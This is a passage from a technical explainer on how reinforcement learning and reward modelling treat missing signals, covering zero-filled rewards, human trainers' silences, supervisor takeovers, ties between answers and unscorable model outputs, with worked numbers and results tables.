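The researchers fixed this by treating "finished" as a state with a reward of its own. They added a marker for it to the data and let the discriminator score it like any other state. If that reward is r per step, finishing is worth

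0.99 × r / (1 − 0.99) = 99r

on top of the last step's reward. In the three-position example, an r of 0.3 would make finishing worth about 30. Delaying that by two steps would cost about 0.6, twice what the agent gains by repeating the move from 1 to 2. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. In a task where the expert never falls, the discriminator can learn to give the finished state a low reward, so the same method works for both kinds of task.

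### The case for filling in zeros

Despite these problems, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that replacing missing rewards with zeros often works well. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, without letting it try anything new. In their setting, each recorded step includes the situation, the action and the next situation, but only a small part of the data includes the reward. Their method, unlabeled data sharing, sets the missing rewards to zero and trains as usual.

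The zero in this method stands for the lowest reward the task allows. If a task's rewards run from −10 to 0, filling in zeros would give every unlabeled step the highest possible reward, so the engineer must either fill in −10 instead or add 10 to the recorded rewards first.

An unlabeled step is useful because it shows where an action leads. Suppose the labeled data show a robot going from a doorway to a goal, and the unlabeled data show it going from a distant room to the doorway. If the unlabeled steps are given a reward of zero, the algorithm can still calculate the value of walking to the doorway, which is the value of being there multiplied by 0.99 for each step it takes. Without the unlabeled data, the robot has no information about how to leave the room.

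Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the resulting policy performs:

return of learned policy ≥ return of recorded behaviour − reward bias − sampling error + policy improvement.

The recorded behaviour is the average policy that produced the combined data. Policy improvement is the gain from training on those data, and it grows with the distance between the learned policy and the recorded behaviour. Sampling error comes from having too few examples of each situation, and it shrinks in proportion to the square root of their number. Reward bias is the cost of the wrong zeros:

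1/(1 − γ) × the sum over situations and actions of (b − l) × u × r.

Here b is how often the recorded behaviour takes that action in that situation, l is how often the learned policy takes it, u is the share of those steps without a label, r is the true reward, and γ is the discount factor.

More unlabeled data reduce the sampling error but can increase the reward bias, so the method helps when the reduction is larger. Yu and colleagues describe three such cases:

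- **The labels are a random sample.** If 1% of steps have labels everywhere, zeros reduce every average reward to 1% of its true value and leave the order unchanged. The bias term then can't hurt a policy that improves on the recorded behaviour.
- **The two parts of the data differ in quality in a helpful way.** If the labeled steps come from an expert and the rest are mediocre, low rewards for the rest are roughly right. If the unlabeled steps are numerous and better than the labeled ones, they improve the recorded behaviour that the policy starts from.
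- **The task is long and labels are scarce.** Reward bias grows with 1/(1 − γ), but sampling error grows with its square. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

The method should fail when the labeled data are mediocre and the unlabeled data are no better, because the extra steps then add wrong rewards but little useful behaviour.

### What the experiments found

Yu and colleagues tested these predictions on the simulated hopper with 10,000 labeled steps and about a million unlabeled ones. "Expert", "medium" and "random" describe the policy that produced the steps, and a score of 100 is roughly expert level. The last column gives the score when the algorithm had the true rewards for all steps.

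| Labeled steps | Unlabeled steps | Labeled data only | Zeros | Zeros with reweighting | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
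| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

The largest gains came from unlabeled expert data. With medium-quality labeled data, adding expert steps with rewards of zero raised the score from 28.7 to 106.7, almost the same as with true rewards. But this is weak evidence about the effect of zero rewards, because offline algorithms of this kind keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data. A million expert steps therefore help almost regardless of their rewards.

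Zeros did the most harm when the labeled data were medium and the unlabeled data random. Adding the unlabeled data with zero rewards lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9, whereas adding them with their true rewards raised it to 38.9, so the wrong rewards caused the drop. The score also fell when medium unlabeled data were added to expert labeled data, but true rewards did no better there, so that drop came from adding the medium data, whatever their rewards.

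The amount of unlabeled data also mattered. With random labeled steps and only 10,000 unlabeled expert steps, training with zero rewards for the unlabeled steps scored 10.0, while training with their true rewards scored 71.9. With 100,000 unlabeled expert steps, the scores were 81.8 and 96.3.

Reweighting keeps the zeros but gives some unlabeled steps more influence than others. The algorithm estimates the long-term value of each unlabeled step and compares it with the median for the labeled steps. The weights range from near 0 for steps well below the median to near 1 for steps well above it. Reweighting raised the worst score from 9.9 to 33.2, slightly better than dropping the unlabeled data. It also beat plain zeros in every other row except the one where all the data came from an expert.

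The method's most striking result came from AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Yu and colleagues combined about 10,000 labeled expert steps with a million unlabeled ones. In the medium maze, setting the missing rewards to zero scored 82.7, compared with 17.2 for using the labeled data alone and 83.1 for using the true rewards. In the large maze, it scored 33.1, or 47.1 with reweighting. A reward predictor, trained on the labeled steps to fill in the missing rewards, scored 0.0 in both mazes.

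Most of the imputed zeros in AntMaze were correct, however, because the robot earns 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and the unlabeled data show it walking to other places. The experiment shows the value of keeping unlabeled steps, but it is a weak test of how wrong labels affect learning.

The Meta-World robot-arm tasks provide a better test. The arm had to open or close a door or a drawer, and training for each task included unlabeled data from the other three. About 60% of that unlabeled data showed the arm succeeding at the new task, so most of the zero rewards assigned to it were wrong. Training with zeros still led to an average success rate of 56.4%, compared with 33.4% for labeled data alone, 41.0% for a reward predictor and 59.4% for true rewards.

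Door closing was a large exception to the average. The door usually started closed in the other tasks, so 99.2% of the data borrowed for door closing counted as successful. The policy trained with zeros succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the one trained with predicted rewards. The exact gap is uncertain because the results for zeros varied widely between runs and even true rewards reached only 48.3%. Wrong zeros didn't hurt in the drawer-closing task, where 91.6% of the borrowed data counted as successful. The policy trained with zeros succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for predicted rewards. Labeled data alone already reached 99.0% on that task, so the policy had little need of the borrowed data.

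Tasks with a different reward at every step were also harder for the method. A simulated walker learned to run forward, run backward and jump, with each missing reward set to the lowest reward in that task's data. The average score was 797, compared with 927 for training on labeled data alone. Reweighting raised the average to 1,029.

### Why predicting the reward can be worse than writing zero

Reward prediction failed in AntMaze even though it uses information that a constant reward of zero does not. Yu and colleagues suggest that predictors generalize poorly from so few labels. The AntMaze labels also came only from an expert, who never visited most of the maze.

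They also point out that overestimating a reward does more damage than underestimating it. An underestimate may keep the policy from learning something good, but an overestimate steers it toward the cases where the prediction is wrong. An imputed zero can't be an overestimate when zero is the lowest possible reward.

Suppose a predictor wrongly gives 0.1 per step to a corner of the maze that the expert never visited. With γ = 0.99, staying there forever appears to be worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. Reaching the goal earns a single reward of 1 and ends the episode, so this small error is enough to make the robot ignore the goal.

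More labels can close much of the gap between the reward predictor and zeros. In a hopper test with expert labels and medium unlabeled data, the predictor scored 51.7 and zeros scored 64.4 with 10,000 labels. With 20,000 labels, the scores were 96.7 and 99.2. When the labeled steps came from a random policy, the predictor still trailed with 20,000 labels, scoring 47.5 to 59.9 for zeros. Low-quality data contain few examples of high rewards for a predictor to learn from.

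### Predictions that fall back to zero

Later methods combine the two approaches by lowering a predicted reward when the prediction is uncertain. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build on one of these, a 2023 method called Provable Data Sharing. It fills each blank with

max(predicted reward − uncertainty penalty, 0).

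The penalty is small for steps that resemble the labeled ones and large for unfamiliar steps. If the model predicts a reward of 0.7, the filled-in reward is 0.5 with a penalty of 0.2 and 0 with a penalty of 0.9. The method therefore fills in zero, as Yu and colleagues do, for steps too unlike the labeled ones, and its rewards move toward the true ones as labels accumulate. In the maze example, a large penalty on the unvisited corner would remove the false reward of 0.1.

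The theory behind this method also helps explain why a few labels can be enough. Its bound on the policy's shortfall has one part that depends on the labeled data and grows with 1/(1 − γ), and another that depends on the unlabeled data and grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). Each part is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data it depends on. Leaving aside other factors, at γ = 0.99 the two parts are equal only with 10,000 times as many unlabeled samples as labeled ones. The original proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, and Lai and colleagues extend it to more flexible functions.

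*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also places a lower bound on the missing rewards. Many offline methods instead use cautious estimates of long-term value or a cautious model of what happens next. Being cautious only about the rewards makes learning considerably simpler.

A different solution treats the missing labels as a positive-unlabeled problem. In *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2024) had a few expert demonstrations and many demonstrations of unknown quality. An earlier method gave every expert step a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this can work badly when many of the other steps are as good as the expert's. Yu and colleagues, however, found that zeros worked better when more of the unlabeled data succeeded. The results may differ because of how strongly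 each algorithm keeps the policy close to the unlabeled behaviour.

Ghosh and colleagues use the non-negative loss from the section on recommender systems to estimate d, which is higher the more a step resembles the expert's. They set the reward to

log(d / (1 − d)),

with d limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. Rewards then run from about −2.2 to 2.2, and a zero marks a step that is as likely as not to be expert-like. The policy imitates the high-reward steps and uses the others to learn how to reach situations that the expert knew how to handle. In tests on seven environments, it performed consistently well whether the extra data contained many expert steps or few.

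### Choosing which rewards to label

When labels are expensive, a developer can also choose which missing rewards to fill in with real ones. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for a learner that fills the remaining blanks with zero or the lowest reward. Paying for a label that turns out to be the lowest reward changes nothing for this learner, because the default was already right. The useful labels correct a wrong zero where the reward affects the policy.

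Trying every selection is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 situations out of 100. Chaudhari and colleagues compared simpler rules, such as labeling the most common situations or adding labels one at a time, choosing each by how much it improved the policy. Adding labels one at a time often came close to the best selection, but it requires testing many intermediate policies. The most valuable labels guided the agent along the best route or helped it return after a mistake. With good selections, the learner needed far fewer labels to reach a nearly optimal policy.

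Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, used the labels to train a cautious reward model instead of leaving the other blanks at zero. They prove that the policy's shortfall is at most

a term fixed by the unlabeled data + 2α/(1 − γ) × the typical reward uncertainty along the best policy's path,

where α sets how cautious the reward model is. New labels can reduce only the second term, and only if they reduce uncertainty about places the best policy would visit. A label in a remote corner of a maze may teach the reward model a great deal without improving the policy at all.

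Nobody knows the best policy's path in advance, so the method uses the current policy's value estimates to choose which steps to label. It picks steps whose rewards are uncertain and that can lead the agent to situations that currently look valuable. After each new label, it retrains the reward model and the policy, then chooses the next step. In tests across several domains, it performed almost as well with few labels as with full labeling.

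## What do a human teacher's silences and skipped comparisons mean?

A person who trains an agent live watches it act and can reward or punish each action, usually by pressing a button. Nobody responds to every action, and what a silence means depends on the trainer's habits. If a dog trainer gives treats and never scolds, silence means the dog got it wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds means the dog got it right.

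Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, measured how common these habits are. Participants taught an animated dog to chase away rats that approached from 12 positions. The researchers called trainers balanced if they responded to more than half of the dog's correct moves and more than half of its wrong ones. Reward-focused trainers responded to most correct moves but stayed silent on most wrong ones, punishment-focused trainers did the reverse, and inactive trainers seldom responded.

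| Trainer's habit | Sessions with volunteers | Sessions with paid online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The researchers recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training forums. In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more experience training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused. The paid workers earned a bonus if the agent learned well, which gave them a reason to respond to everything. Some of them trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, but this did not significantly change how they gave feedback.

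### A Bayesian update for a silent step

Loftin and colleagues built an agent that works out what a silence means from the trainer's habits. In their model, the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. Let s1 be the chance that the trainer stays silent after an action they think is correct, and s0 the chance that they stay silent after one they think is wrong. Then

- chance of silence if the action was correct = (1 − ε)·s1 + ε·s0
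- chance of silence if the action was wrong = ε·s1 + (1 − ε)·s0.

After a silent step, the agent multiplies the odds that its action was correct by the ratio of these two chances. Suppose a rat appears and the dog, which knows nothing yet, runs left. There are four possible directions, so the chance that left is correct starts at 25%. The table shows how one silence changes that chance if ε is 0.1.

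| Trainer | s1 | s0 | Chance of silence if correct | Chance of silence if wrong | Chance that left is correct after a silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 7% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 60% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |

An explicit reward from any trainer multiplies the odds that the action was correct by (1 − ε)/ε, or 9. Silence from a punishment-focused trainer multiplies them by about 4.6, so two silences are stronger evidence than one reward. Silence from a balanced trainer doesn't change the odds, so the agent can discard that step.

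An agent that misjudges its trainer's habit can become more confident in wrong moves. If it assumes a punishment-focused trainer but has a reward-focused one, silence after a wrong move raises its confidence in that move to 60%. It will then repeat the move, get more silence and become even more confident.

Recording silence as a fixed number works less well, even if the number has the right sign. Suppose an agent averages the rewards for each action and records a punishment-focused trainer's silence as +0.5. If an action has received one explicit reward of 1, each silence then lowers its average toward 0.5, even though the silence is further evidence that the action is right.

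The agent doesn't have to know the trainer's habits in advance. Once explicit feedback has settled the right move for some rat positions, the agent can check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves there. It then scores each possible move by

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences),

where α is always positive if the trainer is right more often than not. The sign of β depends on the estimated habits: negative for a reward-focused trainer, positive for a punishment-focused one.

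### Tests with human trainers

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) compared agents in two user studies. In the first, the Bayesian agent learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. Two other agents averaged feedback as +1 and −1. The one that dropped silent steps learned the whole task in 17% of sessions, and the one that recorded them as 0 did so in 19%. These results are little evidence about how to treat silence, because the Bayesian agent in that study assumed a balanced trainer and therefore ignored silent steps as well. Its advantage must have come from how it used explicit feedback.

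The second study is better evidence. All its participants came from dog-training forums, where reward-focused habits are common. An agent that estimated each trainer's habits learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the same kind of agent that always assumed balanced habits. Only 26 people finished training at least one agent, but the difference was statistically significant.

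The model assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same. About 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study followed one strategy throughout, although in 7% the trainer began as reward-focused and ended as balanced. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a change that is harder to handle, in which a trainer may save effort by rewarding a good action less and less as the agent adopts it. Such a trainer's silence suggests a mistake early in training, but later it may only mean that the trainer considers the lesson finished.

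### When not taking over counts as approval

People who supervise robots and self-driving cars often watch the machine work and take over when it does something unacceptable. Researchers usually treat the machine's behavior between takeovers as approved. This is the opposite of implicit negatives in recommender systems, where a missing response counts as disapproval.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, a 2020 paper, used this default to train a small robot car. The car learns a cost for every action in every situation and picks the cheapest action. The training data set three kinds of limit on these costs:

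- Actions the supervisor allowed must cost less than a threshold B.
- Actions in the last 15 steps before a takeover must cost more than B.
- While the supervisor is driving, their chosen action must cost less than the alternatives.

The loss for an allowed action is max(0, cost − B), which is zero for any cost below B. Silence therefore means that the action is good enough but not necessarily the best available, which is weaker approval than a thumbs-up.

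The researchers compared this method with one that imitates the supervisor's corrections and drops everything else. On the real car, the imitation method learned to turn right without collisions in 560 steps, while the new method needed 1,120. But the imitation method had learned mostly from emergency recoveries, and its car weaved around the track. Its steering was about 60% jerkier than with the new method, which also learned from the supervisor's silence.

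*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns a supervisor's takeovers into rewards for reinforcement learning. The step just before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0. Because 0 is the highest reward, an unsupervised stretch is scored as perfect. The supervisor doesn't have to perform the task well, as long as they take over at the right moments.

To test how much the timing of takeovers matters, Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors of varying skill. In one condition, the supervisor usually took over when the agent's action was clearly worse than their own, judged by a separate estimate of each action's value. In another, the supervisor took over at random. The scores in the table are averages over three skill levels, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's level.

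| Task | Takeovers as −1, informative timing | Takeovers as −1, random timing | Imitating corrections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 | 37 |
| One-legged hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 |

When takeovers are timed at random, neither the takeovers nor the silences between them indicate which actions were bad. These agents could still learn from the supervisor's own actions and a small starting dataset, which may be why the hopper did well anyway. With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts.

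### Supervisors who are late or not watching

Silence is good evidence that an action was acceptable only if the supervisor would have reacted to a mistake. Suppose 10% of a robot's actions are bad, and an attentive supervisor stops nine in ten of those and never interrupts a good one. After a silence, the chance that the action was bad falls from 10% to 1.1%. If the supervisor is watching only half the time, it falls to 5.8%. If the supervisor is asleep, it stays at 10%, and treating silence as approval means labeling every mistake as acceptable.

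In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tested what happens when supervisors react late. People supervising a simulated car sometimes intervened late without any prompting, either because they didn't react in time or because they waited to see whether the car would correct itself. The table gives the share of test drives that ended early because the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

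| Treatment of the time between takeovers | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (Spencer and colleagues' method) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Dropped (imitating corrections only) | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Weighed by the supervisor's delay | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

On the highway, counting silence as approval produced the fastest car, but that car failed on every drive. Zhu and colleagues explain that when the human takes over late, the dangerous driving before the takeover is counted as approved. On the roundabout, counting silence as approval still worked better than discarding it, so the method can be useful even with some delay in takeovers.

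In their own method, the supervisor afterwards rates how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or could no longer be prevented. A stretch of driving that ended in a takeover must then score worse than a quiet one, provided the supervisor was at least as strict during the quiet stretch. An inattentive supervisor's silence therefore isn't treated as evidence that a stricter supervisor would also have let the driving continue. The method also used extra drives that nobody supervised, but without them its highway failure rate was still only 0.50.

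Even attentive supervisors may not judge one action at a time. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised simulated robot arms over 24 training runs. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not the person took over, but takeovers tended to follow a lack of progress over the preceding steps. Supervisors will often let a single bad action pass if the robot is otherwise making progress, so their silence on one step is weak evidence about that step.

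This matters for testing as well as training, because researchers usually develop these methods with simulated supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms using a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress stalls, and the ranking exactly matched the one from human supervisors. Simulated supervisors that react to single bad actions gave a less accurate ranking. But six algorithms is a small test, and the researchers had tuned their simulated supervisor on human data. Their own training method does not use silence as a signal. It adds a bonus to the supervisor's corrections and otherwise relies on a separate reward for completing the task.

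Even a perfectly attentive supervisor can leave most of the task unspecified. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft that has to land, and a supervisor who stops it only if it descends too fast near the ground. When trained with Luo and colleagues' method, the craft learned to stay away from the ground. The supervisor never interrupts a hovering craft, so hovering earns the maximum reward of 0, the same as landing.

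Pronovost and colleagues' remedy starts from an earlier policy that already knows something about the task. Training then maximizes

−(takeovers) − ω × (distance from the earlier policy),

where ω sets the strength of the second term. Among all the ways of avoiding takeovers, the agent chooses one close to what it was already trying to do, and the craft learned to land. The method also coped better with delayed takeovers. It can't help if the earlier policy contains no information beyond the takeovers themselves, which the researchers confirmed by constructing such a case.

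In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) criticize earlier methods for using silence without modeling why the supervisor held back. Their model of the decision whether to intervene includes what the supervisor would have done and what the supervisor expects the robot to do. A supervisor who expects the robot to brake may wait a moment longer before intervening, whatever the robot is doing now.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

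Zhu and colleagues turn takeovers into comparisons between two stretches of driving. Developers of language models get comparisons directly, by asking people which of two answers is better. Both use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the preference formula from the first section. It can also be written as

P(A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r is the score from the reward model. The formula has no place for "neither", so a pipeline has to decide what to do when a rater can't choose.

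Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave an early and influential answer. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the reward model learned by minimizing

−w·ln P(A) − (1 − w)·ln P(B).

The rater's answer determined w:

- If the rater preferred A, w was 1, and if they preferred B, it was 0.
- If the rater found the clips equally good, w was 0.5.
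- If the rater couldn't compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair.

A tie trains the reward model to score both clips the same, because the loss for a tie is smallest when P(A) is 0.5. Suppose the model currently scores A two points above B, which makes P(A) 0.88. A tie then narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38, while another vote for A widens it with a gradient of only 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. A dropped pair has no effect on the model, which is reasonable if the rater couldn't follow what the agent was doing and so has no opinion to record.

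The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, a single careless vote against an obviously better clip would produce a very large loss.

### Dropping ties exaggerates the difference

Later developers of language models often dropped ties as well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt, split each ranking into pairs and discarded the ties. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a stricter filter. Raters marked how much better their preferred answer was, and Meta trained only on pairs rated "better" or "significantly better".

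Discarding tied pairs saves effort on examples that seem uninformative, but raters tie most often when two answers are close in quality, so the labels are missing not at random. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 see no difference. The gap the reward model learns between A and B depends on how the 60 ties are handled.

| Treatment of the 60 ties | Implied chance that a rater who had to choose would pick A | Gap between the scores |
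|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 75% | 1.10 |
| Counted half for A and half for B | 60% | 0.41 |
| Modeled as a third possible answer | 66% | 0.67 |

With the ties dropped, A looks as far ahead as an answer that beat its rival by 75 votes to 25 with no ties. A policy trained on those scores will give up more of its other good qualities for whatever distinguishes A from B.

The last row uses the Rao–Kupper model, a 1967 extension of Bradley–Terry. A rater perceives the true gap plus some random noise, and declares a tie if the result is too close to zero. If d is the gap and ν is a number of at least 1 that sets how readily people declare ties,

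- chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + ν·e^(−d))
- chance of choosing B = 1 / (1 + ν·e^d)
- chance of a tie = whatever remains.

When ν is 1, ties disappear and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. In the example, d = 0.67 and ν = 4.6 reproduce the 30, 10 and 60 votes. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives a smaller gap because it treats 60 mild or undecided opinions as evidence that the two sides are exactly equal.

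Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on language models in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and its standard version also relies on Bradley–Terry. Standard DPO needs a winner for every pair, so including a tie means naming one of two equally good answers the winner. In translation and summarization tests, adding tied pairs this way made it perform worse. Versions built on Rao–Kupper and on a similar 1970 model by Davidson did not perform worse when the same ties were added.

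The ties also kept the trained models closer to the original model, even with standard DPO. This is useful because a model that drifts far from its starting point often develops odd behaviors that the preference data never rewarded. But the result is only a modest reason to collect ties, because the extended formulas avoided the harm that ties do to ordinary DPO, and a developer can also avoid that harm by dropping the ties.

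Newer tests directly check whether a reward model can recognize a tie. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts with many equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If a model is trained only on comparisons with a clear winner, nothing in its training discourages it from scoring "red" far above "blue".

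### When raters disagree with one another

Raters can disagree about a pair even when each has a clear preference. If five raters split three to two, a pipeline can take the majority's answer, drop the pair or record the split. Recording the split sets w to 0.6, which trains the reward model toward a score gap of 0.41. Taking the majority's answer sets w to 1, the same as for a unanimous vote.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined datasets with several raters per pair and found that most disagreements had causes other than mistakes, which weakens the case for dropping disputed pairs. Some prompts were ambiguous, so raters had different ideas of what the user wanted. Raters also differed over style, such as how long an answer should be, and over whether the chatbot should have refused. Reward models trained in the standard way couldn't distinguish pairs that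 raters agreed on from pairs that divided them.

If the disputed pairs were removed, a reward model would still score answers on those subjects, but it would have to extrapolate from subjects where people agree, and it wouldn't learn that people are divided. Suppose raters agree that a chatbot should refuse to help with a burglary but disagree about a question on lock-picking as a hobby. A model trained only on the agreed cases may learn to score refusal highest, with high confidence, for any question about locks.

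Other evidence favours filtering. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data and used the average gap between their scores for the chosen and rejected answers to estimate how strongly each pair supported its label. Training on the 20% of pairs with the weakest support made a reward model worse on held-out data. For most of these pairs, the ten models on average gave a higher score to the answer the rater had rejected, and reversing the labels helped.

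These findings are consistent if the weakest pairs contain many errors and the other disputed pairs mostly reflect real differences of opinion. A single vote per pair isn't enough to distinguish errors from disagreement. If four of five new raters reverse the original choice, it was probably an error, but a three-to-two split suggests that people disagree. A developer therefore learns more by collecting a few extra votes on disputed pairs than by deleting them.

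### Labels that stop at the first error

Some labels are missing because the instructions told the rater to stop. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people checked language models' solutions to mathematics problems one step at a time. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. Neutral was for doubtful cases, such as a valid but misleading step, and the researchers could decide later whether to count neutral steps as right or wrong.

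In a ten-step solution with an error in step four, the last six steps have no labels. Counting those steps as wrong would penalize correct calculations that merely start from a wrong number, while counting them as right would reward work built on a mistake. Leaving them out avoids both problems, but the model then learns the chance that a step is correct given that every earlier step was correct. If each step has a 10% chance of introducing an error, only 39% of solutions have a label for step ten, and all of those were correct through step nine.

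For scoring a whole solution, that is the right quantity. The probability that all the steps are correct is

P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1) × P(step 3 correct, given steps 1 and 2) × …

and Lightman and colleagues scored solutions by multiplying the step probabilities in this way. The labels after the first error would add nothing to the product. In their tests, the researchers generated many solutions to each problem and let a reward model pick one. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. Today's models solve such problems far more reliably, but the comparison remains useful as a test of the two kinds of label.

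The same default works less well for a model that goes back and corrects its mistakes. A solution with an error in step four and a correction in step six may reach the right answer, but the labels end at step four. A reward model trained on such labels gets no labeled examples of corrections, and multiplying the step probabilities penalizes the whole solution for an error that it later corrects.

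Developers have continued to stop at the first error even when software supplies the labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) removed every step after the first one labeled wrong, because they reasoned that the correctness of later steps no longer mattered. They also used two automatic methods to find the first error and kept only the solutions on which both agreed. This removed about 60% of the data, but the resulting reward model was better at finding errors than one trained on all the labels from the less reliable method. When labelers disagree about where a calculation first goes wrong, one of them has usually made a mistake, so dropping disputed cases does less harm than it would for matters of taste.

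## What happens when a language model's answer cannot be scored?

Grading by software removes the need to wait for human raters, but a program can also fail to produce a score. When developers train a language model on mathematics or programming problems, scores go missing in four main ways:

- The model reaches the length limit before it has stated a result.
- The answer is complete, but the grader can't find or read the result in it.
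- The reference solution is missing or unreadable, so the grader has nothing to compare the answer with.
- The grader times out or crashes, or the sandbox does. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the grader can safely run the model's code.

When an answer cannot be scored, pipelines often record a reward of 0. The effect of that zero on training depends on the other rewards in the same group.

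### One missing score among four answers

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, and the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Two answers are correct, one is wrong, and the grader crashes on the fourth. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, so the missing reward can affect the advantages of all four answers. The table shows these advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation.

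| Treatment of the fourth answer | Each correct answer | Wrong answer | Fourth answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as 0 | +0.75 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Dropped before calculating the mean | +0.67 | −1.33 | none |
| Counted as 0 in the mean, then dropped | +0.75 | −1.25 | none |
| True score, if it was correct | +0.50 | −1.50 | +0.50 |
| True score, if it was wrong | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A reward of 0 is halfway between right and wrong, but the group's mean is 0.25, so training makes the unscored fourth answer slightly less likely. Dropping that answer before calculating the mean raises the baseline for the other three from 0.25 to 0.33. Giving the fourth answer the average of the other three scores would have the same effect on their advantages, because its score would then equal the group's mean.

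If the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, recording a missing score as 0 treats the unscored answer as wrong. In a group of two correct answers, one wrong answer and one unscored answer, the rewards are then 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so the wrong answer and the unscored one both get an advantage of −0.5.

The scale from −1 to 1 looks safer, but there the direction of the error depends on how hard the prompt is.

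| Scores of the other three answers | Group mean, with the blank as 0 | Advantage of the unscored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, −1, −1 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −0.75 | +0.75 |

The crash counts against the answer on an easy prompt and in its favour on a hard one. In the last row, the three scored answers are equally bad, so the policy would learn nothing from them alone, but because of the blank, the fourth answer is treated as the group's only success. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 raises its advantage to 1.5.

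If all four scores are missing and the pipeline records them as 0, every advantage is 0 and the group gives the policy no signal. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that the group can still affect training, because some training losses include terms that don't depend on the reward, such as one that keeps the model's choices varied. Groups without advantages give those terms more relative weight, so He and colleagues left such groups out of each batch.

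### What Hugging Face's trainer does with a missing reward

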